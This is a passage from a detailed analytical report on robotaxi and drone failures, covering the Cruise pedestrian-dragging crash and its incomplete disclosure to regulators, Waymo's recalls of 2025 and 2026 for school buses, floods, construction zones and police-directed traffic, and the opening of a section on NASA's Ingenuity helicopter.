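Exponent's own braking calculation suggests otherwise, because a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have stopped the car short of her. She landed in the lane at that moment, so software that waited for her to land would have had no time to detect her. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, so software that reacted to that collision would have had much more time. The parts of the analysis that Cruise redacted may contain a reason for the more cautious conclusion.

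Exponent also compared the robotaxi with a reasonable human driver, estimating that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking, so only the quickest would have stopped in time. If most careful drivers would have hit her too, the robotaxi's first impact with her is weaker evidence of a defect. Koopman objected that the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, and this car did not start braking especially quickly.

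The comparison also depends on its starting point. Koopman began with the woman still in front of the robotaxi, which more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane. If the car had slowed down instead, it would have been further away when she landed and would have needed less distance to stop. Koopman also argued that accelerating may have broken a California law on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks, though his safety argument holds even if it did not. The legal claim is less certain because the law lets a driver take other action to protect the pedestrian instead of slowing.

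### Why the car started moving again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious the impact was and which side of the car was involved, then chose a response. It could order an emergency stop or an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over out of traffic.

The software located the impact using tracking data from just before the collision. According to Exponent, the woman was by then largely hidden from the lidars supplying this data, and they could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

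The car should still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping. A correct map would probably have prevented the dragging on this street, but the side-impact error would have remained and could have caused a dragging elsewhere.

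In Tempe, Uber's software lost a pedestrian's tracking history each time her label changed. Exponent found that labels didn't affect the Cruise car's response after the collision, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The software misjudged the woman's position, so recognising her more reliably would not by itself have corrected the car's response.

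The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. It stopped the car only because the wheels weren't turning together as expected, which it treated as a malfunction. Koopman noted that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Its design didn't require it to wait for them.

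Assessing the dragging doesn't require estimating how fast a human driver could have reacted, because the car had already stopped and only had to stay still. Exponent itself wrote that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

### Three statements of the cause

Exponent assigned separate causes to the robotaxi's first impact with the woman and to the dragging. It attributed the first impact to the Nissan's collision with her, and listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. It identified the robotaxi's mistaken conclusion that it had been in a side impact as the root cause of the dragging, and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman took this as a reason to look beyond such faults to the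 insufficiencies of specification and performance that ISO 21448 covers.

Cruise's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), gave a narrower account. It covered 950 driving systems and only their behaviour after a collision. Cruise described the defect as software that could make the car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. The company entered "NR", for "not reported", in the box for the cause and didn't mention the map. The remedy was an update to the collision detection software. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with this update.

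Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a fuller version of the filing, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company called the crash a "singular incident" and said it was recalling the software "in an abundance of caution". The fault is not negligible at that rate, since road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, as Koopman pointed out in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

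Koopman relied only on the published reports, but he named more causes than either Exponent or Cruise. Quinn Emanuel had written that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman called this "narrowly true", but argued that a robotaxi must be able to respond sensibly to other people's mistakes, and that the Nissan's driver had no part in the decision to pull over. He also criticised Exponent for changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepted the car's confidence in its own prediction as a reason to accelerate, but excused the car's slow reaction by comparing it with a human driver's.

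### Design, testing or deployment

Neither Exponent nor Koopman sorted these causes into design, testing and deployment gaps. The rough sorting below uses the same definitions as for earlier crashes.

| Claim | Source | Label | What might have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accelerated towards a pedestrian in its lane | Koopman | Design gap | Slowing while she was in the crosswalk |
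| Software didn't consider that the Nissan might hit her | Exponent, Koopman | Design gap | Braking when their paths converged |
| Software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | Exponent, Cruise | Design and testing gap | Staying still when a struck person's position is uncertain; simulating people on the ground |
| Map had the wrong label for the lane edge | Exponent | Testing gap | Checking the map against the street |
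| Software didn't recognise legs beside the wheel | Koopman | Testing gap | Training and testing with people partly under the car |
| Car moved without waiting for remote staff | Koopman | Design gap | Requiring a person's approval |
| Car had no safety driver | Koopman | Deployment gap | A driver who could stop the car |

The last label is open to dispute. California had authorised Cruise to operate without safety drivers, and the car was on a street where the company intended it to drive. The label fits only if the software still needed supervision. Koopman thought the software did need it, and cited earlier incidents when Cruise cars blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews.

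There is better evidence for the testing gap. After the crash, Cruise took about three weeks to search its driving data and simulate comparable situations, so it evidently had the tools to examine this kind of collision, although by then it knew what to look for. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the actual sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", but a useful test didn't need to include the Nissan. A simulated person lying in front of the car might have been enough, and people can end up there in many ways.

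The public reports don't show whether Cruise's engineers overlooked this hazard or identified it and accepted the risk. If they accepted the risk, more testing might not have made a difference.

There is little evidence of an intrinsic limit. Predicting exactly where a car will throw a person may be impossible, but slowing down near such a collision doesn't require it. Tracking someone close to the bumper is also hard, because the car's body blocks its sensors' view. But a camera had the woman's legs in view, and a rule to stay stopped after hitting a possible pedestrian would have worked without tracking her. Such a rule would sometimes leave cars blocking traffic, for which the city had already criticised Cruise. Koopman suggested that this criticism might explain the decision to pull over so quickly, but the published reports don't confirm it.

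Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary, later found a similar weakness in its cars. On 8 May 2025 a person on an electric scooter hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again (Carrier Management, 2025). Zoox said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that its cars could, in rare cases, set off without continuing to detect a person lying next to them. This suggests that developers share a difficulty with people lying close to a car. The difficulty is not necessarily an intrinsic limit, since both Zoox and Cruise addressed it with software updates.

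### What an inquiry paid for by the company can establish

Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel, which represented Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Exponent inspected the car, replayed its data frame by frame and spoke to Cruise's engineers. An outside researcher could hardly have obtained that access without Cruise's cooperation.

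Some of the two firms' findings also hurt Cruise, their client. Exponent had no obvious commercial reason to invent a map error or to concede that a human driver would have remained stopped. These findings deserve more trust than those that favoured Cruise, such as the doubt about whether the car could have avoided the first impact.

The inquiry gave a weaker account of why Cruise had built and released the software in that form. Exponent relied on information from Cruise and said it couldn't guarantee that this was complete. It also lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety practices from their work, so they did not examine the kind of management decisions that the NTSB had criticised at Uber.

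The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith complained in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Cruise's redactions to the Quinn Emanuel report hid even the number of cameras on the car. He also noticed that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, and they couldn't interview two remote-assistance contractors whose accounts of the crash were in an earlier internal review. One had recalled seeing the woman on the hood, and the other had seen the car already pulling over. By the time the lawyers learned of them, Cruise had made large layoffs. One contractor declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

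### How incomplete disclosure delayed the explanation

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineering director posted an internal message explaining that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the briefings for its state and federal regulators. The company showed reporters a shorter video that left out the dragging, using screen sharing rather than giving them a copy.

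Cruise's leaders focused on media reports that omitted the Nissan, so public discussion centred on which car had hit the woman first instead of why the robotaxi had moved afterwards. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise. But, as Koopman observed, the city had no power to regulate robotaxis. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had that power, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It reviewed the full video with Cruise on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

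NHTSA received the full video, which showed the dragging, on 3 October, well before it had Cruise's explanation. Cruise omitted the dragging from the written crash reports it owed the agency after one day and after ten days. The company first included the dragging in its 30-day report, which it filed with the recall on 2 November. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, which was a separate question from why this car had moved after stopping.

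Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It attributed the omission of the dragging from the first written report partly to a paralegal working with little oversight. Yet Koopman pointed to messages, quoted in Quinn Emanuel's report, in which a senior lawyer and the communications director approved a draft that did not mention the dragging.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The agreement was a negotiated settlement and doesn't identify which employees had that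 intent, but it is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion.

Cruise had already agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports, as NHTSA announced that September. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

NHTSA closed its pedestrian investigation in January 2025 after analysing 2,759 incident reports that Cruise had identified. These included five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the end of Cruise's business operations as the reasons for closing the case. But the recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision, so NHTSA never reached a public finding on whether they had driven cautiously enough beforehand. Because no Cruise software remained on public roads, there was also no later crash data to show whether the update had worked.

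## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Cruise went out of business before anyone could learn whether its software update worked. Waymo kept operating after each of its recalls, so later incidents give some evidence of whether the company had found the right cause. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed at least five recalls, which concerned stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand. In at least two cases, similar incidents happened after Waymo updated the software.

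### Why the cars drove past school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in other US states, must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and stay stopped while its red lights flash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 automated driving systems because cars that had slowed or stopped for a bus sometimes drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the mechanism in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car out of the way, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its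 stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) out.

The features were older than the August release, but according to Waymo they caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. As a remedy, Waymo changed the software's priorities so that clearing the way no longer outranked staying still for a school bus. It didn't report undoing the prediction change. The release therefore explains when the fault appeared, but the remedy suggests that the priorities were already wrong. With the right priorities, a mistaken prediction about the bus wouldn't have moved the car, so the ranking was a design gap that the new predictions exposed.

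The following chronology combines Waymo's filing with NHTSA's correspondence.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts; first known case |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and identify the mechanism |
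| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo plans a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall |

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's had reported six. Some of these may not have led to citations. Waymo also counted only the citations it had linked to this fault, so some of the violations may have had a different cause.

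Two pieces of evidence suggest that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the six Atlanta cases from May onwards. If the first one happened in May, the August release can't have caused it. Waymo also wrote that its engineers had been analysing "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses, which suggests that some cars did so before the increase. In that case, a perfect fix for the August fault would only have returned the rate to its earlier level.

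### What a regression test would have needed

In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests on new software to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Waymo hasn't published the tests it ran on the August release, but the mechanism of the failure gives a good idea of what a useful test would have had to include.

Testing the prediction software by itself might not have been enough. A new prediction method can be more accurate on average but less accurate for a few kinds of vehicle. A wrong prediction about a stationary bus also causes harm only when other software acts on it. So the test had to run the whole driving system in a scene with a stopped school bus.

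The test also had to continue after the car stopped, because many cars stopped correctly and then drove on. Those cars would have passed a test that ended when they stopped. Engineers would have needed to keep the bus there for as long as children take to board, and to vary the waiting car's position and the surrounding traffic. In the Atlanta case that prompted NHTSA's investigation, the car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side. A test with the car waiting directly behind the bus might not have produced that manoeuvre.

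None of the known violations led to a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed the faulty release. To catch the fault, the test had to fail any car that moved before the bus retracted its stop arm.

Finally, Waymo needed enough scenes to reveal the fault. It said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number was 2,000 a week in autumn 2025, the 12 citations would have come from about 14,000 encounters, or one in roughly 1,200. At that rate, 100 randomly chosen encounters would have had only about an 8% chance of revealing the fault, and Waymo would have needed about 3,600 for a 95% chance. The true failure rate was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. Engineers could also have improved their chances by choosing scenes in which the waiting car was close to the bus's path, rather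 than sampling at random.

A few thousand scenes should be feasible in simulation. They would have been harder to collect on real roads, because Waymo presumably developed the release over the summer, when few school buses were running.

So there was probably a testing gap as well as a design gap. Waymo had validated its fix by early November, so it could test for the fault once it knew about it. It also could have anticipated the scenario without hindsight, because school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day and the law is explicit about what drivers must do. Cruise's engineers, by contrast, would have had to imagine a person lying under the car.

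Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, published that November, reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had described the September incident as an "edge case". The term usually means a rare situation that engineers can't easily foresee. It doesn't fit here, because the situation was common and a software change had made the cars handle it worse.

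### Violations after the update

Austin's school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025. According to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database, the district said five violations had occurred that month after Waymo claimed to have updated the software. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Four days after the letter, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office (ODI), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would comply, had a fix, and would file a recall for the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that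 Waymo agreed to the recall but considered its software fixes sufficient and wouldn't suspend service.

The November violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The old software can't explain later violations. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported two dozen or more violations in Austin, including at least four since the update.

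### The remote agent who answered "No"

The best-documented of these later cases happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The NTSB described it that March in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A westbound school bus had stopped in clear daylight to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

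Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote-assistance agent, an employee or contractor who gives driverless cars information or advice from elsewhere. A fourth passenger vehicle passed the bus before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. No one was hurt.

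The mechanism Waymo described in the recall doesn't seem to explain this case. The NTSB did not indicate that the software had treated the car as blocking the bus. The car stopped, waited while other traffic passed, and moved only after the agent answered. The car broke the law on East Oltorf Street, though the November fix may well have worked as intended there.

The NTSB had not determined a cause, although School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presented the agent's mistake as the NTSB's conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account establishes that the agent's answer was wrong and that the car moved after receiving it, but not why the agent got it wrong. We don't know what pictures the agent saw, how clear or recent they were, or how long the agent had to respond. The passing traffic may also have made it look as if the bus wasn't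 stopping anyone.

The agent's mistake also doesn't explain why the software requested help or why one wrong answer was enough to move the car. The bus was showing strobing lights and two stop arms in good visibility, and an ADS is supposed to recognise these by itself as part of the driving task. Under the definition the NTSB uses, a remote agent only advises the vehicle. If Waymo's system works that way, the software was still responsible for checking the advice against its own camera data. If the software had to accept the answer, the agent was in effect making the driving decision.

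A correct answer from the agent would have kept the car where it was. Better recognition of the bus's signals might also have done so, as might confirmation from a second agent or a rule that the car must wait until it detects that the stop arms have retracted. The last two are design changes that would have protected against the agent's mistake.

After the Cruise crash, Koopman criticised Cruise's design because the car moved without waiting for remote staff. In Austin, the Waymo car did wait, but a person approved the wrong action. Requiring human approval can prevent some software errors, but safety then depends on whether the person can see the scene well enough and knows what their answer will make the car do.

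NHTSA had already asked about remote agents in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), its demand for information of 3 December 2025. It asked how the agents and the software decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface. It also requested all video of remote assistance in each incident. NHTSA defined the system under investigation as the software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to the system's operation. Under this definition, an agent's mistake can be part of a failure of the driving system, so Waymo couldn't exclude it from the investigation by calling it human error.

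The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026 and had not named a probable cause. When it opened the case in January, it expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. The investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route. In the Tempe crash, the Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's decisions among the contributing factors. It will face a similar choice here, although the agent in Novi had a much easier task than an operator who must watch a road for hours.

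### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that by 17 November the updates had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". He repeated the claim in January and pointed out that Austin's school district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. The other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger vehicles.

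The claim may be true, but the published figures can't establish it. Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the totals aren't comparable. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, counted the same way for both groups. Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the company didn't include them in its filing. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and the answer would supply one of the missing numbers.

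Waymo has given only a rough figure of thousands of encounters a week across the country. The four or more violations after the update come from one school district, so dividing them by the national figure wouldn't give a reliable rate. Peña also cited Waymo's record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record is relevant to overall safety but doesn't measure how often Waymo's cars pass stopped buses.

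Even a reliable comparison with human drivers wouldn't establish cause. Waymo's cars could pass fewer buses than human drivers do and still have a fault that the recall didn't fix. Waymo can also change the behaviour of its whole fleet with one update, for better or worse, whereas a city can't retrain all its drivers in two weeks.

### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026 ODI opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. NHTSA opened the query because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing its remedy. The agency wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis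 are still running school bus stop signs*.

In its recall filing, Waymo attributed the violations to a software release. In the January case, a remote agent's answer was the immediate cause. NHTSA is now using a recall query to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and whether the later incidents had other causes.

Most incidents came after the fix, but this alone doesn't show that the fix failed. About two months passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and almost a year between the repair and the query, so even a lower rate of incidents could have produced more of them after the repair. Bus drivers and school districts may also have reported more incidents once the problem was in the news. But if the August fault had been the only cause and the fix had removed it, there should have been almost no incidents afterwards.

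The November fix may have failed in some situations, so that cars still moved to clear the way for a bus. Or it may have worked, and the later incidents came from wrong answers by remote agents, failures to recognise the bus's signals, or whatever caused the violations before August. The January case and the reports from May show that the second explanation is at least partly right. That explanation would mean that Waymo had defined the defect too narrowly, because the recall dealt with only one way a car could pass a stopped bus, and the hazard for children is the same whatever makes the car move.

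Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, though part of the period fell in the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. It is also unclear which change helped, because Waymo had included other improvements around school buses in the November release and may have changed its software or remote assistance again since then.

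### Flooded roads: restriction as a remedy

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. This happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed.

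The sensors and perception software detected the water, but the car slowed when it should have stopped. This looks like a design gap, because a rule to stop for such water would have kept the car out of it. That rule may be hard to write, because the depth of water is difficult to judge from its surface, and a car that stopped for every large puddle would be dangerous on a fast road. According to Waymo, the flooded section was impassable, but the car had detected only "potentially untraversable" water. If the software couldn't distinguish shallow water from deep, the problem was partly in perception.

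Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the event to keep its cars off high-speed roads that were likely to flood. Its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later.

We can't infer much about the cause from Waymo's decision to restrict where and when its cars drive. A restriction keeps the car away from the water without changing how the software responds to it, so it works whatever the cause is, provided the company can predict where the hazard will occur. The restrictions are therefore only weak evidence of a deployment gap, in which the only mistake was to send the cars out in such weather.

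The school-bus recall covered only software from 20 August 2025 onwards, because the fault appeared with a particular release. The flood recall goes back to March 2022, the earliest production date in Waymo's recall filings, which suggests that the weakness was there from the start rather than introduced by an update.

In May NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, but none appears to be public as of November 2026. The delay might mean the problem is hard, or that Waymo considers the restrictions good enough for now. It doesn't establish an intrinsic limit, since nobody has shown that better sensors or software couldn't handle flooded roads. The first restrictions may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its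 cars were entering flooded streets.

Waymo responded quickly to the flood but refused to stop driving during school travel hours in Austin. The district's request would have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours a day, which would have lost Waymo much more business than avoiding some roads in storms. But the restriction would have worked whether the cause was the prediction software, the priorities or the remote agents. The East Oltorf Street incident fell within those hours, so it wouldn't have happened if Waymo had agreed to the restriction and kept it in place through January.

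### Freeway construction zones: restriction, then software

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix failed to recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to better identify and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo again restricted freeway driving, this time until, in its words, "the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a recall of 3,871 systems, describes both sets of incidents.

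According to Waymo, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or did both. The second mechanism resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software prioritised a legitimate goal, such as keeping clear of another vehicle or hazard, when another consideration should have come first. The filing doesn't assign a mechanism to each of the seven Bay Area cars, so we can't tell how often each one was responsible.

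When Waymo first filed the recall in June, it promised only "software improvements" and "additional operational protocols". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the restriction on freeway driving as an interim measure.

Waymo filed an amended report on 2 July with more detail. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned zones and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one anyway. The company began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June, and finished the installation on 29 June.

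Waymo updated the software and then lifted the restriction, which implied that it had found the causes and could correct them. Investigators would probably attribute the priorities to a design gap and the recognition failures to a testing gap. In case failures continued, the remedy also slowed the car inside a zone and made it easier for remote agents to help.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited their repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment, according to The Straits Times' *California bans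 Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV noted that the new incidents had occurred despite the corrective actions Waymo had taken after May. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too.

This is better evidence about a remedy than the figures for school buses, because the sequence is simpler. Waymo took the cars off the freeways, changed the software and put them back, and within about five months some of them were driving into construction zones again. The June fix may still have reduced how often this happened, but that can't be checked because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly. The fix didn't remove the problem, so the explanation it was based on was wrong or incomplete. The traffic break also shows a limit of map changes, because a company can obtain the dates and locations of planned roadworks but can't know in advance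 where the police will slow traffic.

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 systems according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. One, 26E086, concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo is still working on a remedy. For the second time in a year, Waymo was relying on restrictions while looking for a software fix to the same kind of problem.

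### A car that stopped for an officer, then drove on

The other November recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car moved forward because the intersection looked clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

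Most likely, the software stopped following the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would normally wait for a new signal. If that explanation is right, the problem was a gap in the design, and Waymo could address it without better sensors. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

Uber's software had a related weakness in Tempe, where it discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's label. The outcome also resembles the school-bus violations and the Cruise dragging, because each time the car stopped and then moved again when it should have stayed still. It would make sense to test how such systems decide to move again as carefully as how they decide to stop.

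### The empty cause box

Waymo left the cause box empty on NHTSA's recall form in the school-bus, flood and construction-zone filings. In the filings for its three recalls from 2024 and early 2025, about a towed truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains, the box contains "NR" ("not reported"), as it does in Cruise's filing.

Waymo did provide some explanation in the box for the defect, though the amount varied a lot.

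| Recall | Systems covered | Explanation given under "defect" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24E-013, towed truck (February 2024) | 444 | Software wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed at an angle | Software |
| 24E-049, utility pole (June 2024) | 672 | Four conditions that had to occur together | Software and map |
| 25E-034, gates and chains (May 2025) | 1,212 | How the software detected the object "or" responded to it | Software |
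| 25E084, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | New predictions led the software to treat the car as blocking a priority vehicle | Software |
| 26E026, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Car slowed but didn't stop after detecting water | Restrictions; no final remedy published |
| 26E035, construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the zone | Restrictions, then software |

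The towed-truck case has one of the clearer explanations. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo reported that the software might have wrongly predicted where such a truck would go. On its blog, Waymo (2024) said its investigation had found that the software did predict this wrongly, because of the persistent mismatch between the directions the two trucks were facing. Waymo published this explanation but entered "NR" in the recall report's box for the cause.

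Waymo considered the combination exceptionally rare, and it was probably right. But the second car hit the same truck because it had the same software and encountered the same scene. When every car in a fleet shares a fault, one rare situation can cause several collisions.

The utility-pole filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), is more exact about the circumstances. In May 2024 a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden pole at low speed. Waymo wrote that such a collision required all four of these conditions: a pole inside the road's boundaries with no hard road edge marked around it on the map, a low "damage score" from the perception software, a planned path through the pole, and no other object nearby that would have made the car steer clear. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, so the recall doesn't show which it considered the main cause.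 As with Cruise's mislabelled lane edge, the map error mattered only because of a separate weakness in the software.

The filing on collisions with gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), explains the least. NHTSA had cited seven collisions and Waymo reported nine more, but the filing doesn't separate failures to detect a barrier from failures to respond to it. An engineer would need to know which occurred in each case, because detection failures call for work on perception and response failures call for work on planning. Waymo had started installing the final software update in November 2024, six months before it decided on the recall.

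None of this breaks NHTSA's rules, but a researcher who searched the cause boxes of recall forms would find nothing from Waymo.

NHTSA can demand more in an investigation. In its December 2025 request about school buses, it asked Waymo for the causal factors and failure mechanism of the behaviour, and for a brief explanation of the software's decision-making in each incident. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. With these, investigators could check whether the software had treated the car as blocking the bus. The answers were due on 20 January 2026, and failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million. Waymo may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential, but must then supply a redacted version for the public.

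## Two flying robots: NASA's Ingenuity and Amazon's delivery drones

The Cruise and Waymo robotaxis generally had good estimates of their own position and speed, but misjudged their surroundings or responded to them badly. Two aircraft failures in 2024 began with errors in the aircraft's measurements of their own motion or height. In January, NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, lost track of its speed and crashed on landing. In December, two of Amazon's delivery drones registered a landing while still about 200 feet up and switched off their motors. In October 2025, two more Amazon drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart.

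### How Ingenuity measured its speed

Ingenuity weighed less than two kilograms and travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it to show that an aircraft could fly in the thin Martian air. Communications with Earth took at least five minutes, so nobody could steer it in flight. Operators sent it a flight plan in advance, and it followed the plan by itself.

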